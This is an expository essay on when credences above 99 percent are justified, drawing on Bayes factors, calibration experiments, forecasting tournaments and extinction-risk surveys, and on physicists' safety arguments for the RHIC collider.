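# The burden of proof for credences above 99 percent, especially about the long-run future

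## Near certainty and the burden of proof

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Near certainty means a credence of 99 percent or more, or of 1 percent or less, since someone who gives a claim 1 percent is 99 percent sure that it is false. Most people are nearly certain of thousands of things, such as their own names and the capital of France, and rarely have to defend that confidence. Near certainty is more disputed for other claims, such as that a new particle accelerator is safe or that humanity will be gone in a billion years. Philosophers, statisticians and, more recently, people who study the far future have asked when such confidence is reasonable, and which side has the burden of proof when two people disagree about it.

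The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2021 that people should hesitate to go to 99 percent or above without a good argument, because the burden of proof keeps growing as a credence nears 1. He was replying to AGB, who had asked in *AGB's Quick takes* (2020) why anyone expects humanity to last a billion years. AGB thought that everyone has extreme credences about some things, because long conjunctions produce them. For example, the chance of thirty heads in a row from a fair coin is about one in a billion. Christiano and AGB could both be right. To tell whether they disagree, we need a measure of evidence and a clear sense of "burden of proof", which can mean at least three things.

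### Odds and Bayes factors

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, 99 percent is 99 to 1, and 99.9 percent is 999 to 1. Near 100 percent, large differences in odds look small when written as percentages. Moving from 50 to 55 percent raises the odds by about a fifth, while moving from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies them by about ten.

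Odds are convenient because evidence acts on them by multiplication. A person starts with a prior, the credence held before the evidence in question comes in. The Bayes factor of the evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem that links credences before and after evidence, then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

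An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a Bayes factor of 1 and gives no reason to change one's credence in the claim. The website Clearer Thinking gives the example of Molly, who is suspected of cheating and is wearing a watch. The watch is consistent with cheating, but it isn't evidence of it, because she would be just as likely to wear one if she were honest.

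Starting from even odds, reaching 99 percent requires a Bayes factor of 99, and reaching 99.9 percent requires 999. A prior of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99, so a factor of 99 only raises the claim to even odds, and reaching 99 percent requires 99 × 99, or 9,801. The table gives the Bayes factor for each change in credence.

| Prior | To reach 50 percent | To reach 99 percent | To reach 99.9 percent |
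|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 99 | 999 |
| 10 percent | 9 | 891 | 8,991 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 9,801 | 98,901 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 million | about 99 million | about 999 million |

Christiano's claim holds along every row, since each further nine requires about ten times as much evidence. But the evidence required depends as much on the starting credence as on the final one. A person who starts at 99.9 percent needs no new evidence to stay there, and bringing that person down to even odds takes evidence with a factor of 999 in the other direction. So calling a credence of 99 percent demanding means little without saying what the starting credence was, and two people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about which of them is overreaching.

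### Three meanings of "burden of proof"

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courtroom, where, as Cargile recalls in *On the Burden of Proof* (1997), it originally referred to something that a judge determined. The court accepted some claims as true, and the judge could assign the work of proving other claims to either party. Outside court, people use the phrase to mean a duty to argue, an amount of evidence, or the level of confidence that an action requires, and they easily switch between these meanings.

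Whoever bears the burden of proof loses by default if they offer no argument. Richard Whately, the English logician to whom many later theorists of argument trace their principles, held in 1828 that a presumption in favour of a view means that the view stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, not that the view is probable. The burden lies on whoever disputes the view. Whately called such a presumption a "pre-occupation of the ground", in a passage quoted by Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (2012). Philosophers still disagree about whether any claim deserves this privilege. Those whom Rescorla, in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?* (2009), calls dialectical foundationalists think that a listener's challenge alone does not oblige a speaker to defend certain assertions, and that making such an assertion shifts the burden to the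 listener. Rescorla's view is broadly egalitarian and holds that every assertion needs defending once someone challenges it.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, think that uneven burdens of proof are much rarer than the textbooks suggest, and that they make sense mainly where people care about something more than the truth. To protect rights, a New Zealand court dismissed a marijuana charge because the police search had been illegal, although officers had found the drug in the defendant's pocket. A handyman who borrows a ladder may ask its owner to vouch for it, because a fall would be much worse than leaving the gutters uncleaned. In an inquiry that aims only at the truth, a default position tends to get in the way. In Dare and Kingsbury's example, gastroenterologists treated excess acid as the default explanation for stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall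 and Robin Warren began reporting a link with a bacterium in 1983, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the default therapy until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury admit that the example is not clear-cut, because the existing drugs worked and were safe, which gave some reason for caution. They also allow exceptions where an uneven burden helps to bring out the truth, as in tax law, where taxpayers must prove their income because they have the records.

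Aijaz and colleagues base their paper on the distinction between a requirement to have evidence and a duty to present it in conversation. A person who believes something should have enough evidence for it whether or not anyone asks. The duty to argue can pass back and forth during a discussion, but the requirement to have adequate evidence stays with whoever holds the belief, even after they meet it. In the terms of the table, the size of this requirement is the Bayes factor needed to get from a person's prior to their present credence.

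The remaining use is a threshold for action, as when a jury may convict only if it has no reasonable doubt. Here the costs of the two possible mistakes fix the level. Suppose that acting on a claim that turns out false (a false positive) costs *a*, that failing to act on a claim that turns out true (a false negative) costs *b*, and that correct decisions cost nothing. For someone with credence *p* in the claim, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* and holding back has an expected cost of *pb*. Acting is the better choice when *pb* is larger than (1 − *p*)*a*, which is to say when

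*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If a false positive is 10 times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. Dare and Kingsbury repeat the legal saying that it is better for a hundred guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail. If that means a wrongful conviction is 100 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 100/101, so a jury that believed the saying would convict only when it was at least about 99 percent sure.

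The threshold drops to 1 percent when a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless precaution. A 1 percent credence in the danger is then enough to justify the precaution, and a person who wants to skip it must be more than 99 percent sure that the danger is absent. How bad each error would be has no bearing on how probable the danger is. It can be reasonable for a juror to be 95 percent sure that the defendant did it and still vote to acquit.

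Christiano's claim is about an amount of evidence. He adds that "100 is getting to be a big number", which fits odds of roughly 100 to 1 but would make no sense as a remark about who has to argue. Later in the same comment, though, he thinks the burden is clearly on the confident person to argue once the probabilities in question are down to 10 percent or 1 percent. The move from an amount of evidence to a duty to argue needs its own defence. Dare and Kingsbury discuss a similar case in science, where the champion of a new theory seems to carry a heavier burden than the defenders of a consensus. On their account, both sides owe the same quality of support, but the defenders have already done most of their work. By the same reasoning, people who say 60 percent and people who say 99 percent both owe an account of their figure, though the account for 99 percent will probably have to be longer.

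Christiano's principle includes the word "probably" because the evidence a credence needs depends on the prior. Giving a single ticket in a lottery of a million a 50 percent chance of winning sounds moderate, but it takes far more justification than giving it a one-in-a-million chance. A rule that the more extreme party must always argue first would put the burden on the wrong person here. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, examines candidate rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, the degree of belief or the consequences, and concludes that none of them helps. Christiano's principle seems to be a degree-of-belief rule if it is read as a rule about who must argue. As a claim about evidence, it still holds if the evidence is measured from the prior.

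### Why extreme credences are ordinary

Some near certainties are unavoidable. When possibilities exclude one another, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent or more. Suppose that a stranger could have any one of a million names. At least 999,900 of those names must then get less than 1 percent, and this counting is enough to justify being more than 99 percent sure, for each of them, that it is not the stranger's name.

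Counting yields near certainty about what is *not* the case, but becoming nearly certain of one particular name takes evidence. Mark Xu argues in *strong evidence is common* that evidence this strong is common. He gives the example of someone asking his name and being told. He puts the prior odds that a person is named Mark Xu at a generous 1 to 1,000,000, and guesses that the person who asked would afterwards have taken a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's licence said the same. If so, his answer had a Bayes factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits (24 successive doublings of the odds). A Wikipedia page on a country's capital, or the output of a computer algebra program, can be equally strong evidence. In an earlier post, *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, Xu admits that when he applies the rule explicitly, he tends to put the strength of evidence between 1:100 and 100:1. Anyone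 who does that with a single piece of evidence, starting from even odds, will end up between about 1 and 99 percent. Some of the reluctance to go past 99 percent may come merely from this habit.

Xu makes two slips with his figures, though neither affects his main point. Odds of 20 to 1 are 95 percent, so his story about the name falls short of near certainty. Reaching 99 percent would have required a Bayes factor of about 99 million. Xu also writes that a stock trader who wants to be 50 percent sure of being among the best 1 percent of traders needs evidence of 200 to 1. The right figure is 99 to 1; evidence of 200 to 1 would make the trader 67 percent sure.

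Readers raised a more serious objection. Duncan Sabien felt that the argument involved some sleight of hand, and Marcello Herreshoff suggested where it might be. He proposed that huge Bayes factors occur mostly when they lift an improbable hypothesis into serious consideration, and much less often when they lift a serious hypothesis to very high confidence. Xu's name example fits this pattern, since about 20 of its 24 bits raise the probability from one in a million to even odds, and only the last four or so raise it from there to 95 percent.

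Herreshoff uses the driver's licence to illustrate why going further is hard. Suppose that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery. Then no inspection of licences can make anyone more than 99.9 percent sure that the man in front of them is Mark Xu, because a real licence and a perfect forgery look the same. More generally, when a rival hypothesis predicts the evidence as well as the claim does, the Bayes factor between the two is 1, and the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged. To be 99 percent sure of a claim, a person therefore needs the rivals that would have produced the same evidence to have a combined probability of no more than about 1 percent.

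That share depends on the claim as well as the evidence. One commenter on Xu's post remarked that suspicion would have been justified if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Someone really called Lee Kuan Yew would be just as likely to give that name as Xu was to give his own, but a joker or a liar is far more likely to choose a famous name than an obscure one.

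People can also overshoot by counting the same evidence several times. In the same discussion, Satvik Beri, who works in data science, named this as a major source of overconfidence. Seven independent observations, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a joint Bayes factor of 128 and raise even odds to more than 99 percent. If all seven repeat one original report, the factor is 2 and the credence should be 67 percent. The two situations can feel much alike. Calibration is the match between stated credences and how often the claims prove true, so people who feel 99 percent sure are well calibrated if they are right 99 percent of the time.

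The same evidence can also be strong for one claim and weak for another. *weak evidence is common*, a reply to Xu, gives the example of a person who says no when asked whether they are evil. The answer is fairly strong evidence that the person speaks English but weak evidence that they are not evil. Xu's strongest examples, such as a person's name and a country's capital, rely on direct reports from someone who knows the answer or from a reliable source, and nobody has such reports about the next million years.

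### Reasons to stop short of certainty

The British statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the principle that only logical truths should have probability 1 and only logical falsehoods probability 0. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The principle is sound because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a Bayes factor, and odds of 0 stay 0 whatever the factor, so a person who starts with a prior of 0 can never find out that they were wrong. This argument counts only against absolute certainty, not against credences above 99 percent, and Lindley himself accepted a credence of one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese.

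The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel sets a much lower ceiling on credence. In *1% Skepticism* (2015), he reports a credence of about 1 percent that some radically sceptical scenario is true, meaning that a large part of what he ordinarily takes for granted is false. He recommends 0.1 to 1 percent to everyone else, give or take a factor of ten. His first case is dreaming. Sitting in his office, he has good grounds to think that he is awake, because his experience is detailed, stable and continuous with his memories, and he has pinched himself. He thinks a credence of 90 percent would be absurdly low and 99.9 percent is about right, but 99.999 percent is too high because researchers disagree about what dreams are like. He gives a 20 percent chance to being wrong about the general character of dreams and, if he is wrong, a 20 percent chance to often having dull, office-like experiences in his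 sleep. Together these give a 4 percent chance that he often has such experiences while asleep, and he sees no good way to get from that to only a 0.001 percent chance that he is dreaming now.

The argument skips a step between those two figures, which is the share of office-like experiences that would be dreams if such dreams were common. For the final figure to be as low as 0.001 percent, that share would have to be about one in 4,000, which seems too low for something common. So the argument holds up, though it rests on guesses, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges. He also considers philosophical arguments that would make it rational to be completely sure of being awake, but replies that he is not sure enough of the philosophy. His reply is an example of model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model or argument that yields a probability is right.

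Schwitzgebel also gives about 0.1 percent each to the possibility that he lives in a small or short-lived computer simulation and the possibility that he is a chance assembly of matter with false memories. But he gives less than 0.0001 percent to the idea that aliens removed his brain last night and are feeding it false experiences, because nothing else he believes supports it. He is therefore more than 99.9999 percent sure that it did not happen, apart from a small reserve for scenarios he has overlooked or underrated. So he avoids extreme credences only where he has some positive reason for doubt, such as the fact that people dream every night.

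If Schwitzgebel is right, nobody should be much more than 99.9 percent confident in any claim that would be false in a dream or a brief simulation, which includes most claims about the outside world. This hardly matters in an ordinary dispute, because the doubt applies equally to both sides. The parties can set it aside by asking how probable the claim is if the world is roughly as it seems. Schwitzgebel did this himself on a flight descending through fog into New York. He put his chance of dying in a crash at perhaps one in a million, and only afterwards considered the roughly one-in-a-thousand chance that he was in a short-term simulation that might soon end. That possibility did not make his estimate of the risk of air travel wrong.

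The doubt does matter in decisions with lopsided stakes. Walking to the library while thinking about dream research, Schwitzgebel leapt into the air in case he was dreaming and could fly. He reconstructs the choice with a credence of 0.3 percent that he was dreaming, a loss of 0.1 from a foolish hop if he was awake, and an average gain of about 50 from trying if he was dreaming. With those values, the formula gives a threshold of 0.2 percent, so the leap was worth making, though it would not have been if he had been 99.999 percent confident that he was awake.

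## How often people are wrong when they feel certain

Psychologists test calibration by asking questions with known answers, recording how sure people say they are, and counting the mistakes. In several such experiments, people who called themselves certain were wrong about 10 to 30 percent of the time. If the same error rate applied to claims about the world at large, it would be a good reason for the hesitation Christiano recommends. But some professionals do much better, and critics object that quiz questions are unusually tricky.

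### Sure answers to quiz questions

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a series of experiments on extreme confidence in 1977, which Plous, in *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter, describes in some detail. In the first, people answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave each answer a probability of being right, from 0.5 to 1. The researchers then looked only at the answers with a probability of 1. Between 70 and 85 percent of them were correct. (Absinthe is a liqueur, but many people confuse it with amethyst.)

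Because the participants may have misunderstood probabilities, the researchers asked for odds in the second experiment. Odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Participants saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they said which was more frequent in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. Up to about 3 to 1, the stated odds matched the participants' accuracy fairly well, but accuracy hardly rose at higher odds. Participants in a replication were still far too confident, even though the researchers first gave them a twenty-minute lecture on odds and a chart that converted odds into probabilities.

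| Stated odds | Share correct if well calibrated | Actual share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 or more (after the lecture) | at least 98 percent | about 80 percent |
| 100 to 1 | 99 percent | 73 percent |
| 1,000 to 1 (after the lecture) | 99.9 percent | about 83 percent |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99 percent or more | 85 to 90 percent |

When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they made 27 times as many mistakes as their odds implied, and at 10,000 to 1 and above they made at least a thousand times as many as implied. The higher odds were still somewhat informative, since those answers were right more often than answers at 100 to 1. But the stated odds rose at least a hundredfold, while the odds that would have matched the results rose only from a little under 3 to 1 to between 6 and 9 to 1.

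People might also write down a large number without meaning it. To check, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 42 participants whether they would bet on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better. Thirty-nine said yes, and would have lost more than $140 between them. In a final study the researchers actually played the bets, and 13 of 19 participants agreed to gamble. Those 13 were wrong on 12 percent of the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, where such odds allow for at most 2 percent. Each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the experimenters had not waived the debts. So most participants took their odds seriously enough to risk a few dollars on them.

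For evidence with higher stakes, Plous cites a review by Hugo Bedau and Michael Radelet, who found 350 cases in which American courts had convicted innocent people of capital or potentially capital crimes. He also notes that before a space shuttle exploded on the programme's twenty-fifth mission, NASA officially estimated the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle in 25 launches would have been 1 in 4,000. These cases show that people can be badly overconfident even when lives are at stake. They don't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the sound convictions and accurate engineering estimates alongside them.

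People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. In studies of this, participants give a range that they think has a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, for example of a country's population. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, reports that 20 to 50 percent of the true values fell outside such ranges, instead of 2 percent. In 1982, the same researchers reported an average of 32 percent across nearly 15,000 judgments.

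### People who get feedback

Weather forecasters are an exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them well calibrated in 1976, and in data that Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published in 1984, forecasts of rain and snow matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly. Plous adds that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence. He contrasts the weather forecasters with a group of physicians who were far too sure that their patients had pneumonia.

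The usual explanation is feedback. A forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this for years. Laboratory training also helps, but the benefit seems narrow. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes a programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received a report on their calibration after every session. Almost all the improvement came after the first report, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. If that is typical, a good record in one field is rather weak evidence that a person's near certainties in another are reliable.

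### The choice of questions

A deeper objection is that the experimenters produced part of the overconfidence by asking misleading questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, assume that people who don't know an answer rely on cues. Someone who has to say which of two German cities is larger might pick the one with a football team in the top national league. In the late 1980s that cue gave the right answer for 91 percent of the pairs of large West German cities in which only one had such a team. A person who used the cue and said "91 percent" each time would be well calibrated on pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers like questions where the obvious cue fails. Most people wrongly think that New York is farther north than Rome, so a quiz is more likely to include that pair than Berlin and Rome. The same person would look overconfident on a quiz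 full of such questions, even though the cue is a good one.

Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| | General-knowledge questions | Random pairs of cities |
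|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 66.7 percent | 70.8 percent |
| Share correct | 52.9 percent | 71.7 percent |
| Share correct when 100 percent confident | 72.4 percent | 90.8 percent |

The average overconfidence vanished on the random pairs. To check whether cities are just an easier subject, the researchers picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. The overconfidence came back on those 50. This fits their explanation, but the selection partly produces the result, since picking questions that many people got wrong will make almost any group look overconfident.

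For claims above 99 percent, the bottom row of the table matters more than the averages. Random sampling cut the error rate among the students' "100 percent" answers from 27.6 to 9.2 percent, but they were still wrong about one time in eleven when they were certain. Gigerenzer and colleagues think the remaining errors occur because people say "100 percent" when they think they remember the answer outright, and sometimes they remember wrongly.

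Some errors at the top of the scale would appear even if people had no bias towards confidence. Nobody can be more than 100 percent sure, so any mistake in turning a feeling into a number at that end makes the number too high. At the bottom of the scale, where people say "50 percent", any such mistake makes the number too low. The students' answers on the random pairs fit this pattern, with too little confidence at the low end and too much at the high end. The students may therefore not have been arrogant, but a listener deciding how far to trust someone who says "100 percent" still has to allow for the error.

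At the end, the researchers asked the students how many of their answers in each confidence category were right. For the "100 percent" category, the students guessed 93.0 percent on average, and the true figure over both sets of questions was 88.8 percent. So one way to get a more accurate estimate from someone who feels certain may be to ask how many of their claims of that kind will turn out to be true.

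The objection can go further than Gigerenzer and colleagues took it. Experimenters don't ask people for their own names or the colour of grass, although such questions make up a large part of what people are certain about. People would probably be wrong about far less than 9 percent of a random sample of everything they feel sure of. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people are often underconfident when they get more than 80 percent of the answers right. The experiments therefore test certainty on questions that people often get wrong. Disputed claims are usually of this kind too, because people rarely dispute the easy ones.

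### Political experts

Nobody can fill a test with misleading questions about the future, because nobody knows the answers yet. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for about 20 years. A review of his later book *Superforecasting* puts the total at 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 percent of the events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called a sure thing did not.

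These figures make the experts look slightly more overconfident than they were. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question on a scale from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. An expert who used only whole numbers would have had to write 0 for an outcome they thought had a 4 percent chance. A fair reading of 0 is therefore "less than about 5 percent", and of 10, "more than about 95 percent". Even on this reading, the "impossible" events happened at least three times as often as they should have, and the "sure things" failed at least five times as often.

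The questions were also not a random sample of the future. People who write forecasting questions tend to ask about governments that might fall and borders that might move. Experts who felt certain would have been right more often on duller questions. Tetlock and his co-authors complain in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Epstein, who calls the experts "horrific forecasters", could be one of those reviewers. Most of the forecasts covered the next one, three or five years, so they are better evidence about near-term events such as elections than about the far future.

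### Testing and scoring the last few percent

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The project collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, but the forecasts covered only about 500 events, too few to test calibration at every level of confidence. A thousand forecasts that give the same event a 99 percent chance are close to a single test, because they all depend on the same outcome.

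A single forecaster's record is even harder to interpret. Suppose she has said "99 percent" about 100 independent questions. If her true accuracy is 97 percent, she still has about a 19 percent chance of making at most one mistake and looking perfectly calibrated. She also has about an 8 percent chance of making three or more mistakes and looking overconfident if her true accuracy is 99 percent. A hundred resolved questions are barely enough to distinguish 97 percent accuracy from 99 percent, and distinguishing 99 percent from 99.9 percent takes many more.

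The way that tournaments keep score matters as well. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's loss on a question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that she gave to what actually happened. For someone who is right with probability *q* and always says *p*, the expected loss is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

The tournaments from 2011 to 2015 used a different rule, the Brier score. Its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Under both rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true hit rate, but the penalties for extreme overconfidence are very different. The table gives the expected losses for a forecaster who is right 97 percent of the time.

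| What she says | Logarithmic loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.171 | 0.0340 |
| 97 percent | 0.135 | 0.0291 |
| 99 percent | 0.148 | 0.0295 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.208 | 0.0299 |
| 99.9999 percent | 0.414 | 0.0300 |

Under the logarithmic rule, someone who is right 97 percent of the time loses about one and a half times as much on average by saying 99.9 percent as by saying 97 percent. She would do about equally badly by saying 86 percent, which most people would call timid. Nearly all of the loss at 99.9 percent comes from the 3 percent of cases in which she is wrong, when she loses 6.9 instead of 3.5. If she said 100 percent, a single mistake would give her an infinite loss, which is a form of Cromwell's rule.

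The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for rounding 97 percent up to 99.9999 percent. A tournament that uses it gives forecasters little reason to distinguish 97 percent from near certainty, so a good Brier score is weak evidence that a person's extreme forecasts are sound.

Under the logarithmic rule, a person who states 99.9 percent instead of 97 percent has a lower expected loss only if she is right more than about 99.1 percent of the time. None of the groups in the experiments above came near that rate on the answers they were surest of.

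Forecasters with excellent records have underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk in which superforecasters (people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments) and experts in the relevant fields made predictions and tried to persuade each other. According to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI progress that then occurred, and the experts had given 24.6 percent. An average of 9.7 percent is odds of only about 9 to 1 against, which isn't near certainty, though it could hide individual forecasts of 1 percent or less. And when a question has many possible answers, even a good forecaster will give a modest probability to the one that turns out to be right.

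### Percentages and "1 in X"

The probabilities discussed so far were too extreme, but a survey by the same institute suggests that many people may have no stable probability in mind for very rare events. The institute asked 912 American college graduates how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. The superforecasters in the tournament gave 1 percent and 0.38 percent, and the experts gave 6 percent and 3 percent.

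In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" instead. Before they answered, they saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming president of the United States. The median for extinction was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than the earlier 5 percent, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million. The typical respondent's confidence that humanity would survive the century had risen from 95 percent to more than 99.99999 percent.

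This fits the complaint that figures like 1 or 99 percent are partly an artefact of asking for percentages. But the follow-up both changed the format and gave respondents a list of examples, some of them extremely improbable, and either change could have lowered the answers. A survey that gave the same ten examples as percentages, or used "1 in X" with milder examples, would help to separate the two effects. The comparison also covered only the public. Superforecasters and experts, who have more practice with probabilities or had thought about the subject before, may be harder to sway, but even a much smaller effect would matter. A drop by a factor of only a thousand would turn the experts' 3 percent for AI into about 1 in 33,000.

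The survey also doesn't show which format gives more accurate answers. The smaller numbers aren't necessarily better, even though people gave them just after being reminded what a really small chance is. The 1977 participants who rated causes of death could also give huge odds, and they claimed a million to one when they should have claimed less than 10 to 1. When a change in wording moves a person's credence by a factor of 750,000, neither answer is worth much as a prior without some further argument for it.

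### From error rates to a single claim

None of these studies can show that a particular claim deserves less than 99 percent, because calibration is measured over a long series of judgments. As Lichtenstein and colleagues point out, if someone gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and it turns out to be false, that alone doesn't make the assessment wrong. Most of the studies also pool many people's answers, so the average error rate may not fit the person making the claim.

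A listener can still use the error rates as a starting point. Suppose he knows only that a stranger gives a claim odds of 1,000 to 1. If the claim resembles the questions about causes of death, he should put the odds nearer 5 to 1. If it resembles the random pairs of cities and the stranger is certain, the odds should be about 10 to 1. If the claim is about the stranger's own name, 1,000 to 1 may be too low. The right odds depend on the reference class, the set of similar cases from which he takes the frequency, and the experiments don't establish which class a new claim belongs to.

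Once the stranger gives her reasons, the listener can assess those instead. A claim that rests on counting, such as that a given ticket will not win a lottery of a million, does not depend on anyone's feeling of confidence, so the error rate for quiz answers does not apply to it. A careful argument for a 99.9 percent credence also differs in kind from a guess about leukaemia and drowning. Gigerenzer and colleagues limit their own theory to immediate reactions and exclude "the product of long reflection".

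Having reasons for an answer does not guarantee calibration, though. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case study of a young man in four instalments, and asked the same multiple-choice questions about his personality after each one. After the first instalment they were 33 percent confident on average and got 26 percent right. Each further instalment gave them more material to support their answers and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90 percent were overconfident.

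The kind of reasons people look for seems to affect their calibration. Koriat and colleagues had 68 people answer ten questions in the ordinary way, and ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Average overconfidence fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percentage points, and most of what remained was in answers that people had rated at 90 percent or above. In a second experiment, people picked an answer and then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason in favour made almost no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing a reason against improved calibration, although the drop in overconfidence, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, was too small to be statistically reliable. Some people also struggled to argue against their own answer. Of the 66 asked for a reason against it, 11 wrote only or mostly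 reasons in its favour.

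## Whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth

Physicists who judged the safety of two particle colliders claimed far more extreme probabilities than anyone in a quiz experiment, and they had much better arguments. One machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which smashes gold nuclei together. The other was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which mostly collides protons. Before each started up, some people feared it could destroy the Earth. Hardly any physicist expected that, so the dispute was about how sure they could be that it would not happen. Being 99 percent sure was nowhere near enough, because everyone's life was at stake.

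### The feared events

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues wrote at the request of Brookhaven's director, examines three ways RHIC might end the world. In one, a collision creates a black hole that swallows the planet from the inside. The collision would have to squeeze enough mass into a small enough space, and the physicists calculated that RHIC would fall short by a factor of about 10²², even on very generous assumptions.

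Another fear concerns empty space. The vacuum around us may not be in its lowest possible energy state, in which case a violent enough collision could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. (The vacuum could also decay without any collider, which would limit how long anything can survive.)

Jaffe and colleagues focused mostly on strangelets. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter, which nobody has observed, would also contain strange quarks and might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, a strangelet, would be dangerous if it had a negative charge, because it would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, since electrons would surround it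 and shield it from other nuclei.

A strangelet disaster is therefore possible only if strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to start growing, the stable form is negatively charged, and a collision of heavy nuclei can make such a lump. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely, especially the last, because the collisions are extremely hot and a strangelet would be cold. They repeat a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. Under one model, the probability that RHIC would ever make a typical negative strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

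### Collisions in nature

The physicists also had evidence that depends less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting each other and everything else for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. If such collisions could set off a catastrophe, they should have done so already. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first made this argument in 1983, about vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place close enough for the effects to have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶ that RHIC would trigger a decay.

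For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as evidence, because it has no atmosphere and plenty of iron on its surface. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times with at least the energy of collisions in an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used stars instead. They argued that if head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space produced dangerous strangelets, those strangelets would move slowly, new stars would collect them while forming, and each infected star would explode like a supernova. Supernovae are rare, so these collisions must produce dangerous strangelets even more rarely.

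| Feared event | Evidence | Highest probability allowed over ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | Iron nuclei colliding in space | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Vacuum decay | Gold nuclei colliding in space | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Strangelets | Moon: iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Strangelets | Moon: gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Strangelets | Moon: iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
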